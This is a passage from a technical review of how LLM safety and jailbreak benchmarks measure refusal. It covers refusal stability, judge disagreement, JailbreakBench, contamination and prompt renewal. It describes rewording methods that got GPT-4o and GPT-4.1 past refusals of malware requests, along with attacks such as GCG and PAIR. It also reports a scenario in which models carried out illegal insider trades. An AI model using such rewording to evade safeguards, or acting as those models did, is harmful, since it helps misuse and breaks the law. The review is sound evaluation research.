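| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 702 | 105 | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 336 | 37 | 11.0% |

The shares suggest that most refusals are stable, but they are rough because judges disagree most about borderline responses, which are the ones that matter here. Under other reasonable rules for handling these disagreements, the share for GPT-5.6 sol ranges from 1.1% to 29.1%, and under the most permissive rule every model's share is between 21.8% and 34.5%. The study advises against using the figures to rank models.

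Four attempts also miss many prompts that a model sometimes answers and sometimes refuses. A prompt with a 50% chance of an answer has mixed outcomes in four attempts 87.5% of the time, but a prompt with a 5% chance has them less than a fifth of the time. GPT-5.6 sol's share may be low partly because it often repeats itself. In the experiment with 60 questions, 23.3% of its pairs of answers to the same input were identical word for word, compared with under 0.7% for every model outside OpenAI. Such a model can give the same answer every time, even to prompts close to its refusal boundary.

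The counts leave out prompts that a model answered at first and might have refused later. They cover only harmless and controversial prompts, so the share of unstable refusals on AdvBench or HarmBench could be higher or lower.

A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to testing the effect of the boundary. It used 150 requests that Haiku 4.5 had refused when first asked, 50 with mixed outcomes and 100 without. The model received each request ten times directly and ten times after a larger version of it. When the larger version came first, compliance with the mixed-outcome requests rose by 11.2 points for those that asked only for an explanation or opinion, and fell by 8.4 points for those that asked for something usable, such as instructions. Compliance with the other requests changed less. It fell by only 4.0 points, from 5.6%, for explanations or opinions, and by only 0.7 points,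 from 2.3%, for something usable.

The borderline requests had the larger changes in percentage points, as the logistic model predicts. But with only 25 requests in each group, neither the rise of 11.2 points nor the fall of 8.4 was clearly different from zero. The largest relative change was the fall from 5.6% to 1.6%. The experiment also changed the conversation before the request rather than the request itself.

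### Rewording refused requests to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

If a model always gives the same answer to a question, repeating the question can't reveal how close the model is to the boundary, but slightly rewording it may. Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, tried this with requests for ransomware notes, keylogger code and other malicious material that OpenAI's GPT-4o (65 requests) or GPT-4.1 (66 requests) had refused. The model then received 25 reworded versions of each request, which produced 3,274 usable responses across both models.

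The versions used five kinds of changes: giving the model a role, asking for more or less detail, making the request hypothetical, adding limits (such as asking for a description that nobody could act on), and moving the request towards general concepts. Heverin labelled the responses by hand as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and counted both partial and full compliance as escapes.

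| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that were escapes | 4.37% | 5.28% |
| Requests with at least one escape | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| Median entropy per request | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy of all responses together | 0.293 | 0.346 |

Refusal boundary entropy is Heverin's measure of how mixed the outcomes are. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the shares of refusals, partial compliance and full compliance, then

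H = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + q₃ log₂ q₃)

with a share of zero adding nothing. H is 0 when all the responses have the same label, and 1.58 when the three labels are equally common. A median of zero means that for at least half of the requests, all the versions got a refusal. The entropies of 0.293 and 0.346 for all responses together therefore don't describe a typical request. They come from a minority of requests with mixed outcomes.

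The counts support this reading. If every version of every request had the same 4.37% chance of an escape from GPT-4o, about two thirds of the requests would have at least one escape in 25 versions. Instead, all 71 of GPT-4o's escapes came from 18 requests (27.7%), an average of about four each. For GPT-4.1, the same calculation gives about 74% of requests, but Heverin found 31.8%.

Escapes depended more on what a request asked for than on how Heverin reworded it. Requests for ransomware notes led to escapes in 16.0% of the versions on GPT-4o and 24.0% on GPT-4.1, while requests for executable malware led to none on either model. Small changes in wording would therefore change these models' compliance rates more on a benchmark with many requests for ransomware notes than on one with many requests for executable malware.

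Heverin concludes that tests with a single version of each prompt systematically overestimate safety. The study's design can't establish this, because the model had already refused every request in it. The compliance rate therefore started at 0%, and rewording could only raise it. In an ordinary prompt set, rewording would also make the model refuse some requests it had first answered, which could offset some of the increase.

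The study also has no control that repeats the original wording 25 times, so some of the escapes might have happened without any rewording. When a version asks for a general or harmless description, an answer isn't necessarily a failure, because the model may be responding correctly to a milder request. Heverin calls the work exploratory, and it covers only two models and a narrow range of subjects. It is good evidence that refusals differ in stability, but weaker evidence about how often rewording defeats them.

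### The boundary depends on the prompts as well as the model

How close a model is to its refusal boundary depends on the requests. Haiku 4.5 refused 98.4% of HarmBench requests, so it is far from the boundary there. On the 60 questions that ask for negative opinions about institutions, it complied 29.8% of the time. A one-logit change in difficulty would add about three points to its non-refusal rate on HarmBench, but about 24 points to its compliance rate on the opinion questions if those questions were all equally difficult.

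The same requests can also be near the boundary for one model and far from it for another. On the 60 opinion questions, direct compliance ranged from 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 58.8% for GPT-5.6 sol. The study also tried six harmful requests from an earlier persuasion experiment. GPT-5 mini refused five of the six on at least three of four attempts, while GPT-5.6 sol refused only one that often.

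A single value of θ for each model can't describe its safety on every prompt set. If safety were one quantity, a model that was safer than another on one set would tend to be safer on all of them, apart from chance and differences in discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted θ separately for each benchmark, and they found through factor analysis that the eight benchmarks do not share one underlying ability. A researcher therefore can't use a model's distance from the boundary on one set to predict how much its compliance rate will move on a very different set.

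### The test that is missing

Nobody appears to have tested directly, across many models, whether the prompt-set effect is largest at middling compliance rates. The tables that compare standard sets partly fit this prediction, because gaps are small where a model refuses nearly everything. But chance alone would produce the same pattern even if the sets were equally difficult for every model, because sampling error is largest at middling rates. For two sets of 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points when both true rates are 50%, 3 points when they are 5%, and 1.4 points when they are 1%.

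A proper test would need many models with compliance rates from near 0% to near 100%, two sets of several hundred prompts each, and the same settings and judge throughout. Researchers could then subtract the gap expected from chance from each model's measured gap between the two sets, and see whether the remainder is largest for models near 50%. Sampling several responses to each prompt would help distinguish models like Model A from models like Model B.

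They would also have to consider that the difference in difficulty may vary between models. For example, the order of JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT reversed between the smallest and largest DeepSeek models. That could be due to chance, but if it is real, one set isn't a logit easier than the other for every model. The gap would be zero for some model between those two in size, even if that model complied with half of the prompts.

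Fonseca Rivera and colleagues already have responses from 192 models to AdvBench, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Their current scores can't settle the question because they scored each benchmark with a different judge. They searched for refusal phrases in the AdvBench responses, used a general language model for HarmBench, and used a model trained as a judge for SORRY-Bench. A gap between two benchmarks could therefore come from the judges as easily as from the prompts. Rescoring the saved responses with a single judge would remove that problem without querying the models again.

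## Does the choice of prompts change which model looks safer?

Someone choosing between two models may only need to know which one complies less, not the exact compliance rate of either. An easier prompt set could raise every model's rate without changing their order. A change of order is more serious because it would reverse the choice.

### Level and order in three invented models

Suppose Model X complies with 5% of requests on every subject and Model Z with 20%. Model Y complies with 42% of requests about fraud and 2% of other requests. If fraud makes up 20% of a prompt set, Y's overall rate is 0.2 × 42% + 0.8 × 2% = 10%. The table compares that set with three others.

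| Model | 20% fraud | 20% fraud, every request one logit easier | No fraud | 60% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 12.5% | 5% | 5% |
| Y | 10% | 17.5% | 2% | 26% |
| Z | 20% | 40.5% | 20% | 20% |

Making every request easier raises all three models' compliance rates but doesn't change their order. Changing the share of fraud requests changes only Y's compliance rate, but this can move Y to any place in the ranking. Y looks safest if fraud makes up less than 7.5% of the set and least safe if it makes up more than 45%.

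Even a uniform shift can reorder models with similar compliance rates. A model that complied with 9% of requests on every subject in the original set would look slightly safer than Y. On the easier set it would comply with 21%, more than Y's 17.5%.

Real models also comply with some kinds of requests more than others. Xie and colleagues found that Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 had the lowest average compliance on SORRY-Bench. But Gemini 1.5 Flash would have looked safer than Claude 2 on a set of only legal questions, because it was the only model that consistently refused them.

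If a single number described each model's safety, as in the logistic model, and safer models refused every prompt more often, changing the prompts would change the models' ranking only by chance. So if two models scored by the same judge switch places by more than chance can explain, they must differ in more than one way.

### Eight benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to find out how many separate ways models differ in safety. For this analysis they used the 134 of their 192 models that had a valid score on every prompt, and estimated each model's safety separately on each of the eight benchmarks. They then used factor analysis, which finds a small number of underlying quantities (factors) that would reproduce the correlations between the benchmark estimates. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

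They named the factors after the benchmarks that went together:

- **Refusal strictness.** HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, a newer set of harmful requests, are at one end. OR-Bench-Hard is at the other, because its prompts are harmless and a strict model does badly on it.
- **Truthfulness.** This factor combines TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that models should refuse.
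- **Contextual harm.** This combines AdvBench with Health-ORSC, a benchmark about health.

The closest match between two canonical prompt sets was a correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. To see what this means for the order, suppose that safety on both benchmarks follows a normal distribution. The chance that two randomly chosen models come in the same order on both is then

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

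where ρ is the correlation. For 0.89 this is 85%, so about one pair in seven would change places. Most of those pairs would be close together to begin with. Measurement error also lowers the correlation, so the true agreement is probably somewhat better. The result is more impressive because the two benchmarks had different judges, so the order mostly survived a change of both prompts and judge.

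Results on other sets of harmful requests agree less well. Do-Not-Answer loads on the truthfulness factor, which correlates at only 0.01 with refusal strictness. A model's rank on HarmBench may therefore be a poor predictor of its rank on Do-Not-Answer, although both are meant to test refusal of harmful requests.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks. Rankings agreed consistently between capability benchmarks with the same label, such as two tests of one skill, but not between safety benchmarks with the same label. Many safety concepts may have several dimensions, so the researchers do not take this disagreement as a sign that the benchmarks are poorly constructed.

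The number of factors is less certain than the percentages suggest. Some statistical criteria supported three factors and others two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues regard only "at least two" as robust. Two factors are enough to reject a single ranking of models from safest to least safe.

A leaderboard that simply averages HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard can be misleading, because a strict model gains on the first two and loses on the third. The average correlation among the three is −0.18, but it rises to 0.78 if the OR-Bench-Hard scores are reversed so that all three reward strictness.

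### Is AdvBench different, or only its judge?

AdvBench loads on a different factor from HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which might mean that its prompts rank models differently. But AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the two benchmarks in the contextual harm factor, are also the only two that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored by string matching, so the difference could come from the scoring method instead.

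A shared judge can make two benchmarks correlate even if their prompts have nothing in common. Suppose the judge detects refusals by string matching, and some models refuse in unusual words that it misses. Both benchmarks would count those refusals as compliance, and the resulting correlation would look like evidence that they measure the same ability. String matching can make errors large enough to matter, as it did with the translation attack.

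The judge is a plausible explanation because AdvBench consists of blunt instructions to do harm, which "contextual harm" doesn't seem to describe. But AdvBench's prompts also differ from HarmBench's in ways that might affect the order of the models, such as their repetition and uniform wording. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test either explanation.

The contextual harm and refusal strictness factors are only partly separate. Their correlation is 0.65, which by the formula above would put about 73% of model pairs in the same order. The evidence that AdvBench's prompts alone reorder models is therefore weak. A better-supported conclusion is that researchers shouldn't compare an AdvBench ranking scored by string matching with a HarmBench ranking scored by a language model.

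### Does HarmBench measure one thing?

A single benchmark can also contain several dimensions. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined 81 models' HarmBench results from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford. Two language models had graded every response, and the tested model passed an item only if both gave the top score. The researchers removed two items, leaving 398: 199 standard requests, 99 contextual requests and 100 requests for copyrighted text.

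They hid a fifth of the results, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and tested how well each predicted the hidden results. Their main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the statistical model gave to the correct outcome. The best version with a single dimension had a log-loss of 0.322, while a version with separate dimensions for standard, contextual and copyright items had 0.258. This means the typical probability given to the correct outcome (the geometric mean) rose from 72% to 77%. The version with three dimensions did better in all five random splits of the data.

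Copyright was the most distinct of the three dimensions. It correlated at 0.45 with the standard dimension and 0.60 with the contextual one, while those two correlated at 0.79 with each other. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces copyrighted text depends mostly on what it memorised in training, and much less on whether it recognises harm.

With the copyright items removed, HarmBench's standard and contextual items still measured slightly different things. Separating them reduced the log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278, which raises the typical probability assigned to the observed outcome by only about one percentage point. A single HarmBench score without the copyright items is probably a reasonable summary for ranking models on plain requests.

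Copyright prompts make up about a quarter of the full set, so they can determine how similar models rank. If two models do equally well on everything else but one passes 40 more of the 100 copyright prompts, their overall scores differ by ten points. Studies that leave out the copyright prompts might therefore rank models differently from studies that use the full set.

This may also explain why HarmBench agrees so well with SORRY-Bench despite having several dimensions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed only 296 HarmBench prompts, probably because they left out the copyright ones. If so, the correlation of 0.89 may not apply to the full benchmark.

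Combining different kinds of items can also distort comparisons between companies. Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of the same estimated overall ability, and found 13 items on which the two groups had clearly different pass rates. When they matched the models separately on standard, contextual and copyright ability, only one such item remained. They warn that matching on separate abilities could have hidden real differences between the companies, because they estimated those abilities from the same items they were comparing.

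Three other HELM Safety datasets meant to test refusal were of little use for ranking these 81 models. Average pass rates were between 92% and 94%, so a model's rank could depend on only a few responses.

### A fine-tuned model on two prompt sets

Many comparisons are between the same model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). The two versions often have similar compliance rates, so changing the prompts can easily change which one looks safer.

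Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small open models on harmless tasks and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts from four sets. They used Llama Guard 3 to decide which responses were harmful. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its share of harmful responses was well below the original model's on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent.

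A developer who used only SORRY-Bench would conclude that the mathematics training had made Llama safer, and one who used only BeaverTails-Intent would conclude the opposite. The same judge scored both sets, so it can't explain the reversal unless it makes different errors on each.

The difference in prompts may explain this. BeaverTails-Intent contains 500 prompts that GPT-4o classified as harmful rather than merely open to misuse, whereas nearly half of SORRY-Bench comes from categories that some developers permit. Training might have made Llama more cautious about borderline requests and less cautious about blatant ones, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues did not test this.

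Chance could also have contributed. Across all 1,840 prompts, Llama Guard labelled 5.11% of the original model's responses as harmful. At that rate, SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts would produce only about 22 harmful responses, and the measured rate would have a standard error of roughly one percentage point. Averaging each result over four training settings removes some of the noise, but Vishnubhotla and colleagues give no uncertainty interval for the comparison. The case shows that the verdict on a fine-tuned model can reverse in practice, but it is less certain that it would reverse again with a new sample of prompts from each set.

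Changing the judge can reverse a trend even if the prompts stay the same. As Llama 3.2 1B went through five rounds of training on general instructions, the share of its responses that Llama Guard classified as harmful fell, but the share that SORRY-Bench's own judge classified as compliant rose overall. A response can comply without being harmful, so both measurements could be accurate.

### Small models and ambiguous answers

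Rankings differ more among very small models. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 models of 124 million to 4 billion parameters on five benchmarks. For most of the safety tests, GPT-4o scored each response as 0 (harmful), 0.5 (ambiguous) or 1 (safe), and each model's average score determined its rank.

The table shows results for four of the models on HarmBench and on AirBench, a benchmark based on government regulations and company policies. The last two columns break down the HarmBench result into the compliance rate and the non-refusal rate, which includes ambiguous responses.

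| Model | AirBench score | HarmBench score | HarmBench compliance | HarmBench non-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 0.70 | 0.56 | 5% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.67 | 0.86 | 1% | 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.61 | 0.82 | 13% | 23% |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.59 | 0.56 | 1% | 87% |

StableLM had the best AirBench score of all 26 models, but at least 11 of them beat it on HarmBench. The prompts are only part of the reason, because GPT-4o scored the responses using different instructions for each benchmark. A score of 0.5 could mean a partial answer on AirBench, but a response that neither complied nor explicitly refused on HarmBench.

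The treatment of ambiguous answers matters even more for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that wasn't trained as a chatbot. It looks much safer than Qwen when measured by compliance rate (1% against 13%), but much less safe when measured by non-refusal rate (87% against 23%). The judge labelled 86% of GPT-2 Small's responses as ambiguous, probably because the model couldn't produce coherent answers.

Shaik and colleagues recalculated the ranks, counting ambiguous answers as safe, as harmful, as something in between, or not at all. In a subset of 16 models, a model's rank varied by an average of 7.4 places on HarmBench and by less than one place on Simple Safety Tests, which has 100 short and obviously unsafe prompts. Ambiguous labels made up 55% of the results on HarmBench and 6% on Simple Safety Tests. Larger models gave far fewer ambiguous answers on AirBench, so these results are weak evidence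 of how stable rankings are among the leading models.

Rankings by over-refusal can also reverse. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, the Indian model Airavata refused 40.70% of harmless prompts in OR-Bench, while the European model Teuken refused 4.62%. On harmless prompts in XSTest, Airavata refused 1.56% and Teuken refused 11.11%.

### When the order can be trusted

Two models are most likely to keep the same safety ranking across prompt sets if the gap between them is large, the sets test the same kind of behaviour, and the same judge scores all the responses.

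Two models change places when switching prompt sets favors the one that looked less safe by more than the gap between them. The results for direct requests in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* suggest how large a gap must be for the ranking to hold on another set. R1-32B and R1-1.5B had almost the same compliance rate on JailbreakBench, but their rates differed by 15 points on StrongREJECT. Both s1 models complied more often than every R1 model on both sets, but the gap between s1-3B and R1-32B shrank from 17 points on JailbreakBench to about three on StrongREJECT. A five-point lead on one set is therefore weak evidence that the same model will look safer on another.

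Large gaps between models also persist when the judge changes slightly. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models on HarmBench with 12 different wordings of the judge's instructions. The average Kendall's tau between two rankings (the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) was 0.89, so on average about 94% of pairs were in the same order. The safest and least safe models almost always kept their ranks, and the reversals were mostly among the middle four. The prompts and responses were the same throughout, so rankings from a new test would vary at least this much.

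Two prompt sets labeled "safety" may measure different things. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found that its comparisons with older tests were easier to explain after separating refusal tests from content-moderation tests. Refusal tests measure whether the model declines a harmful request, while content-moderation tests measure whether its output contains harmful language, even if it never engaged with the request. Scores on the content-moderation tests correlated negatively with scores on SSP-Bench's own refusal test.

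Benchmarks that cover different risks can fail to agree on which models are safer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ranked 12 models on four benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree perfectly, was 0.10, below the average of 0.25 expected from four random rankings. One benchmark measures whether a model will carry out harmful tasks and another measures whether hidden instructions can hijack it, so there was little reason to expect the same order.

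Showing that two benchmarks rank models differently requires testing many models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) at first found a rank correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety measures across seven models, which suggested that models good at one were bad at the other. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. The 95% interval for a correlation of −0.64 among seven models runs from roughly −0.94 to +0.22, so the first result was not strong evidence of a trade-off.

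Even a large gap between two models may come from only one part of a prompt set. On SORRY-Bench, compliance rose from 12% for Llama 2 70B to 35% for Llama 3 70B. The categories that some developers permit contain enough prompts to account for the whole 23-point rise. On a set limited to violent crime and fraud, the two models might comply at nearly the same rate. Rates for each category would show whether Llama 2 was stricter throughout or mainly on requests that Meta had since decided to allow.

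## What does a public benchmark such as JailbreakBench make comparable?

Two published compliance rates for the same model can differ because of the prompts, the judge, the settings or the code. Chao and colleagues released JailbreakBench in 2024 to remove most of these differences. It provides 100 harmful requests, about half of them new, and standardizes how researchers send the requests and score the responses.

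### What JailbreakBench fixes besides its prompts

| Part | What it fixes | Disagreement it removes |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | The standing instructions each target model receives | One team tells the model to be safe and another doesn't |
| Chat templates | The markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply | Teams format the same request differently |
| Decoding settings | Temperature zero and, by default, 150 tokens per response | Word choice varies at random, and longer answers have more room for harmful content |
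| Judge | Llama 3 70B with fixed instructions | Teams label the same response differently |
| Archive | The prompts, responses and labels from each submitted attack | Teams rebuild an attack differently from its description |
| Benign requests | 100 requests matched by topic to the harmful ones | A model that refuses everything looks robust |
| Leaderboard | One public list of results for attacks and defences | Papers report different models and measures |

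JailbreakBench uses a different system prompt for each target model. Llama 2's prompt instructs it to avoid harmful, unethical and illegal content, while Vicuna's says only that the assistant gives helpful, detailed and polite answers. Two attacks on Llama 2 are therefore tested under the same instructions, but a comparison of Llama 2 with Vicuna also includes the difference between their system prompts, so some of Llama 2's apparent robustness could come from its instructions.

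The archive makes attack prompts available, which shared settings can't do. Many researchers had kept theirs private for fear of misuse. Each record contains the original request, the altered prompt, the response, the judge's label and the number of queries. A later team can send the saved prompts to a new model or give the saved responses to a new judge. Rejudging doesn't require access to the target model, so it remains possible after a company withdraws that model.

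JailbreakBench does not standardise the attacks. It sets no limit on queries, and it accepts both attacks that need access to a model's internal weights and attacks that only send it text. On Vicuna, GCG (the character-string search published with AdvBench) used 256,000 queries per request, while PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, used 34 on average. An attack that combines a hand-written template with random search used two, but that count excludes the queries used to develop the template. The leaderboard therefore compares the attacks' results without showing how they would perform with the same number of queries.

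Many attacks also generate new prompts for each target model. PAIR, for example, was run on Vicuna and Llama 2 with the same base prompts, but the two models received different inputs.

Studies can also disagree because they use different code for the same attack. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) finds that the many implementations of attacks, defences and benchmarks differ in small ways that affect results, and it offers a shared toolbox with a companion package of judges. Chao and colleagues deliberately did not standardise attack code, because a fair test of a defence requires an attack designed to get around it.

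The benign requests are only a rough check. JailbreakBench flags a model or defence if it refuses more than 90% of them, so Llama 2 passes despite refusing over 60%.

### Six judges on the same 300 responses

To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues collected 200 responses to attacks on AdvBench requests and added 100 harmless examples from XSTest. Three experts labelled the responses, agreeing about 95% of the time, and their majority label counted as correct. In the table, false positives are the share of acceptable responses that the judge classified as jailbroken, and false negatives are the share of jailbroken responses that it missed.

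| Judge | Agreement with experts | False positives | False negatives | Jailbreak rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% | 74% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% | 20% |
| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 41% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 40% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% | 42% |

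The last column is calculated from the other three, which together imply that the experts labeled 110 of the 300 responses (37%) as jailbroken. On identical responses, the choice of judge alone could move the rate from 20% to 74%. Switching between the standard prompt sets has mostly had a far smaller effect, so sharing a judge may improve comparability more than sharing prompts.

As judges, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B differ by one response out of 300. Chao and colleagues chose Llama because its weights are public, so anyone can run the same version. GPT-4 is expensive to query, and OpenAI can change it. They also forbid submitted attacks and defences from using the Llama judge, since an attack could otherwise search for responses that fool it.

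Readers cannot use these error rates to correct the leaderboard. If Llama 3 70B wrongly flagged 11.6% of plain refusals, an attack that got only refusals on 100 requests would score about 12%, yet several attacks in the paper scored exactly 0%. The judge's false positives must be concentrated in less clear-cut responses, and the share of those varies with the model and the attack. The attack responses used to test the judge also came only from AdvBench requests, which make up 18 of JailbreakBench's 100. The judge's accuracy could be different on other topics, such as government decision-making.

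### Old models and moving targets

The original paper covers Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version of GPT-4 from January 2024. All four models are now outdated, as are the six judges. Chao and colleagues planned to update the judge and to retest closed models periodically. In January 2026 the project's website still called the benchmark JailbreakBench-v0.

Old results on open-weight models remain useful for comparison because anyone who keeps the model files can run the same model again. Chao and colleagues found that attack success rates differed by at most 1 to 3 percentage points between running a model locally and through a hosted service.

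Closed models are less stable because the system behind a model's name can change while the prompts and the judge stay fixed. After Chao and colleagues released the archive, GCG's success rate on the GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched them. The most popular role-play template in the archive worked on 90% of requests with Vicuna but on none with either GPT model, and the researchers suspect a patch there too. Leaderboard submissions therefore automatically include the evaluation date.

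The set of attacks also goes out of date. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a growing gap between the attacks in a frozen benchmark and those that researchers publish after its release. JailbreakBench can add attacks at any time, but it depends on researchers to submit them.

### A repeatable number for 100 particular requests

JailbreakBench makes it much easier for another team to reproduce a result. But each reproduction uses the same 100 requests, so it doesn't show that the result is a valid measure of what people use it to measure, such as how readily a model helps with misuse in general.

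Chao and colleagues' own data show how much this can matter. They broke down attack success rates by the source of the requests. The following rates combine the two groups of older requests.

| Attack and target model | 55 new requests | 45 older requests | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR on Vicuna | 58% | 82% | 69% |
| PAIR on GPT-3.5 | 65% | 78% | 71% |
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 31% | 38% | 34% |
| GCG on Vicuna | 80% | 80% | 80% |
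| Template with random search on Llama 2 | 85% | 96% | 90% |

PAIR's published rate on Vicuna was 69%. It would have been 82% if the benchmark had contained only the older requests and 58% if it had contained only the new ones, and other teams could have reproduced either figure just as easily.

Chao and colleagues describe the rates as relatively consistent across sources and attribute most of the deviations to differences in the mix of categories. That description is fair for GCG on Vicuna but not for PAIR, where the gap is 24 points (95% interval roughly 7 to 41). That gap is the largest of several, so chance has probably exaggerated it. Even if differences in categories explain the gap, it still matters, because people choose which categories to include.

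Comparisons with earlier papers remain difficult. GCG did worse in JailbreakBench than in previous studies, and Chao and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to harder requests and a stricter judge. Because both changed at once, the results can't show how much each contributed.

A reproducible benchmark is still useful when its validity is in doubt. Critics could find the 24-point gap only because Chao and colleagues published the requests, their sources and the results for each source.

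### What publication costs

A public prompt set can stop being informative because models refuse almost everything in it, as the models in *Safety in Batches?* did with JailbreakBench's direct requests. This saturation may reflect real progress on those requests, and it can happen with a private set too. But a public set also lets developers get models to refuse its prompts without making the same progress on other requests.

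Developers can lower a model's measured compliance on a public benchmark by more than its safety improves if they train it on the benchmark's prompts. For example, a model might comply with 10% of harmful requests of a certain kind. After its developer trains it to refuse 100 published examples, it complies with 1% of those but still complies with 8% of new requests of the same kind. Judged by the published examples alone, the model would seem ten times safer, although most of the change was specific to those examples.

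JailbreakBench's website presents the archived attacks as a way to speed up safety training, and Chao and colleagues expect that training on them will make models safer. This is a reasonable use of the archive, but it conflicts with using the archive for testing, because the saved prompts are no longer an independent test of a model trained on them.

Models may also learn to recognise the form of the test prompts. If training teaches a model to refuse any elaborate role-play, its attack success rate will fall even if the model is no better at recognising harmful aims. JailbreakBench's benign requests would not reveal this, because researchers send them in plain form. It would be better to wrap the benign requests in the same attacks and count how many the model refuses.

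### A published prompt that some models handled worse

*Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, a January 2026 experiment by Aithos, found that several models did worse on published prompts than on new ones. Contamination is usually expected to have the opposite effect. The experiment used a scenario that other researchers had published in November 2023, in which an AI system has a chance to trade on inside information. The scenario isn't part of JailbreakBench.

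Aithos wrote 200 versions of the original with the same meaning, 50 in each of four groups: much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer. Each model received every version 100 times, along with the original. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the model carried out the illegal trade.

Llama 3.3 violated the rule in more than 85% of runs with the published wording but almost never with the much shorter versions. Qwen 3 violated it in about 31% of runs with the published wording and almost never with the much shorter or much longer versions. Claude Sonnet 4 never violated it with any version. Llama 2 violated it more often with longer prompts, and the published wording had no special effect.

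Aithos suggests that seeing the published scenario during training may have made Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3 more likely to fail on it. A model could learn to continue a familiar story of misconduct as readily as it learns to refuse. But Aithos inferred from the models' training dates that they had seen the scenario, and did not test whether they had.

Two findings count against exposure as the whole explanation. Claude Haiku 3 also did worst around the published wording, although Aithos says the model should not have had access to the prompt. Qwen 3 had similar violation rates on other versions of about the same length, so memory of the exact words can't be the only cause. Aithos proposes that the original happens to have a length and structure that provoke violations in older models.

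Selection may explain why. Researchers tend to publish scenarios that produce the behaviour they want to study, and this one had often led GPT-4 to trade illegally. Rewording such a prompt will often make it less effective, even for a model that has never seen it. Researchers could separate selection from exposure by comparing models trained with and without the scenario. Alternatively, they could write new scenarios, choose the most effective wording of each and keep them unpublished.

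With 100 runs, the 85% rate is a fairly precise estimate for one wording. The experiment shows that a researcher can't assume contamination always lowers a compliance rate, or correct for it by adding a few points. It covers only one scenario, so it doesn't show that publication generally makes models less safe.

### Renewing the prompts

One response to saturation and contamination is to replace the prompts regularly. *Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) automates this. The method applies existing attacks to 200 HarmBench requests using four small open models and pools the resulting prompts. An algorithm then picks the prompts that succeeded most often on those four models. Every model under test receives the same selection, whereas in a PAIR evaluation each model gets its own prompts. When the set becomes stale, researchers can add newer attacks or models and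 run the process again.

Zhang and colleagues tested several selection rules on ten other models, which form 45 pairs. They counted a pair as separated if the 95% intervals around the two models' attack success rates did not overlap.

| Single-turn prompt set | Average attack success rate | Pairs separated | Requests represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.4% | 34 of 45 | 100% |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 39 of 45 | 95% |
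| Most successful prompts overall | 81.8% | 32 of 45 | 77.5% |
| Most successful prompts for each request | 73.3% | 38 of 45 | 100% |

The set with the highest success rate separated the fewest pairs of models, even fewer than HarmBench. Prompts that work on nearly every model are little help in telling which model is safer. Choosing the best prompts for each request lowered the success rate by 8.5 points but separated six more pairs and kept every request in the set.

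The algorithm searched for prompts that succeed, so the 81.8% average does not estimate the chance that a model will comply with a malicious user.

Renewal also makes it harder to compare models over time. If one model scores 60% on this year's edition and its successor scores 50% on next year's, the difference could come from the prompts. Researchers would have to run both models on the same edition, which is impossible if a company has withdrawn the older model. Rerunning the process also doesn't replace the base prompts. As long as these come from HarmBench, a developer who has trained a model to refuse HarmBench's requests may still have an advantage, whatever attacks the new edition uses.

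### A baseline before the attack

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, takes another approach. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first directly and then rewritten with known attacks. The requests cover 11 kinds of harm, with 24 for each. The same automated judge scored both sets of responses, using the standard from AILuminate, the consortium's general safety benchmark. The main result is the Resilience Gap:

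RG = safe-response rate on direct requests − safe-response rate under attack

Across all models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

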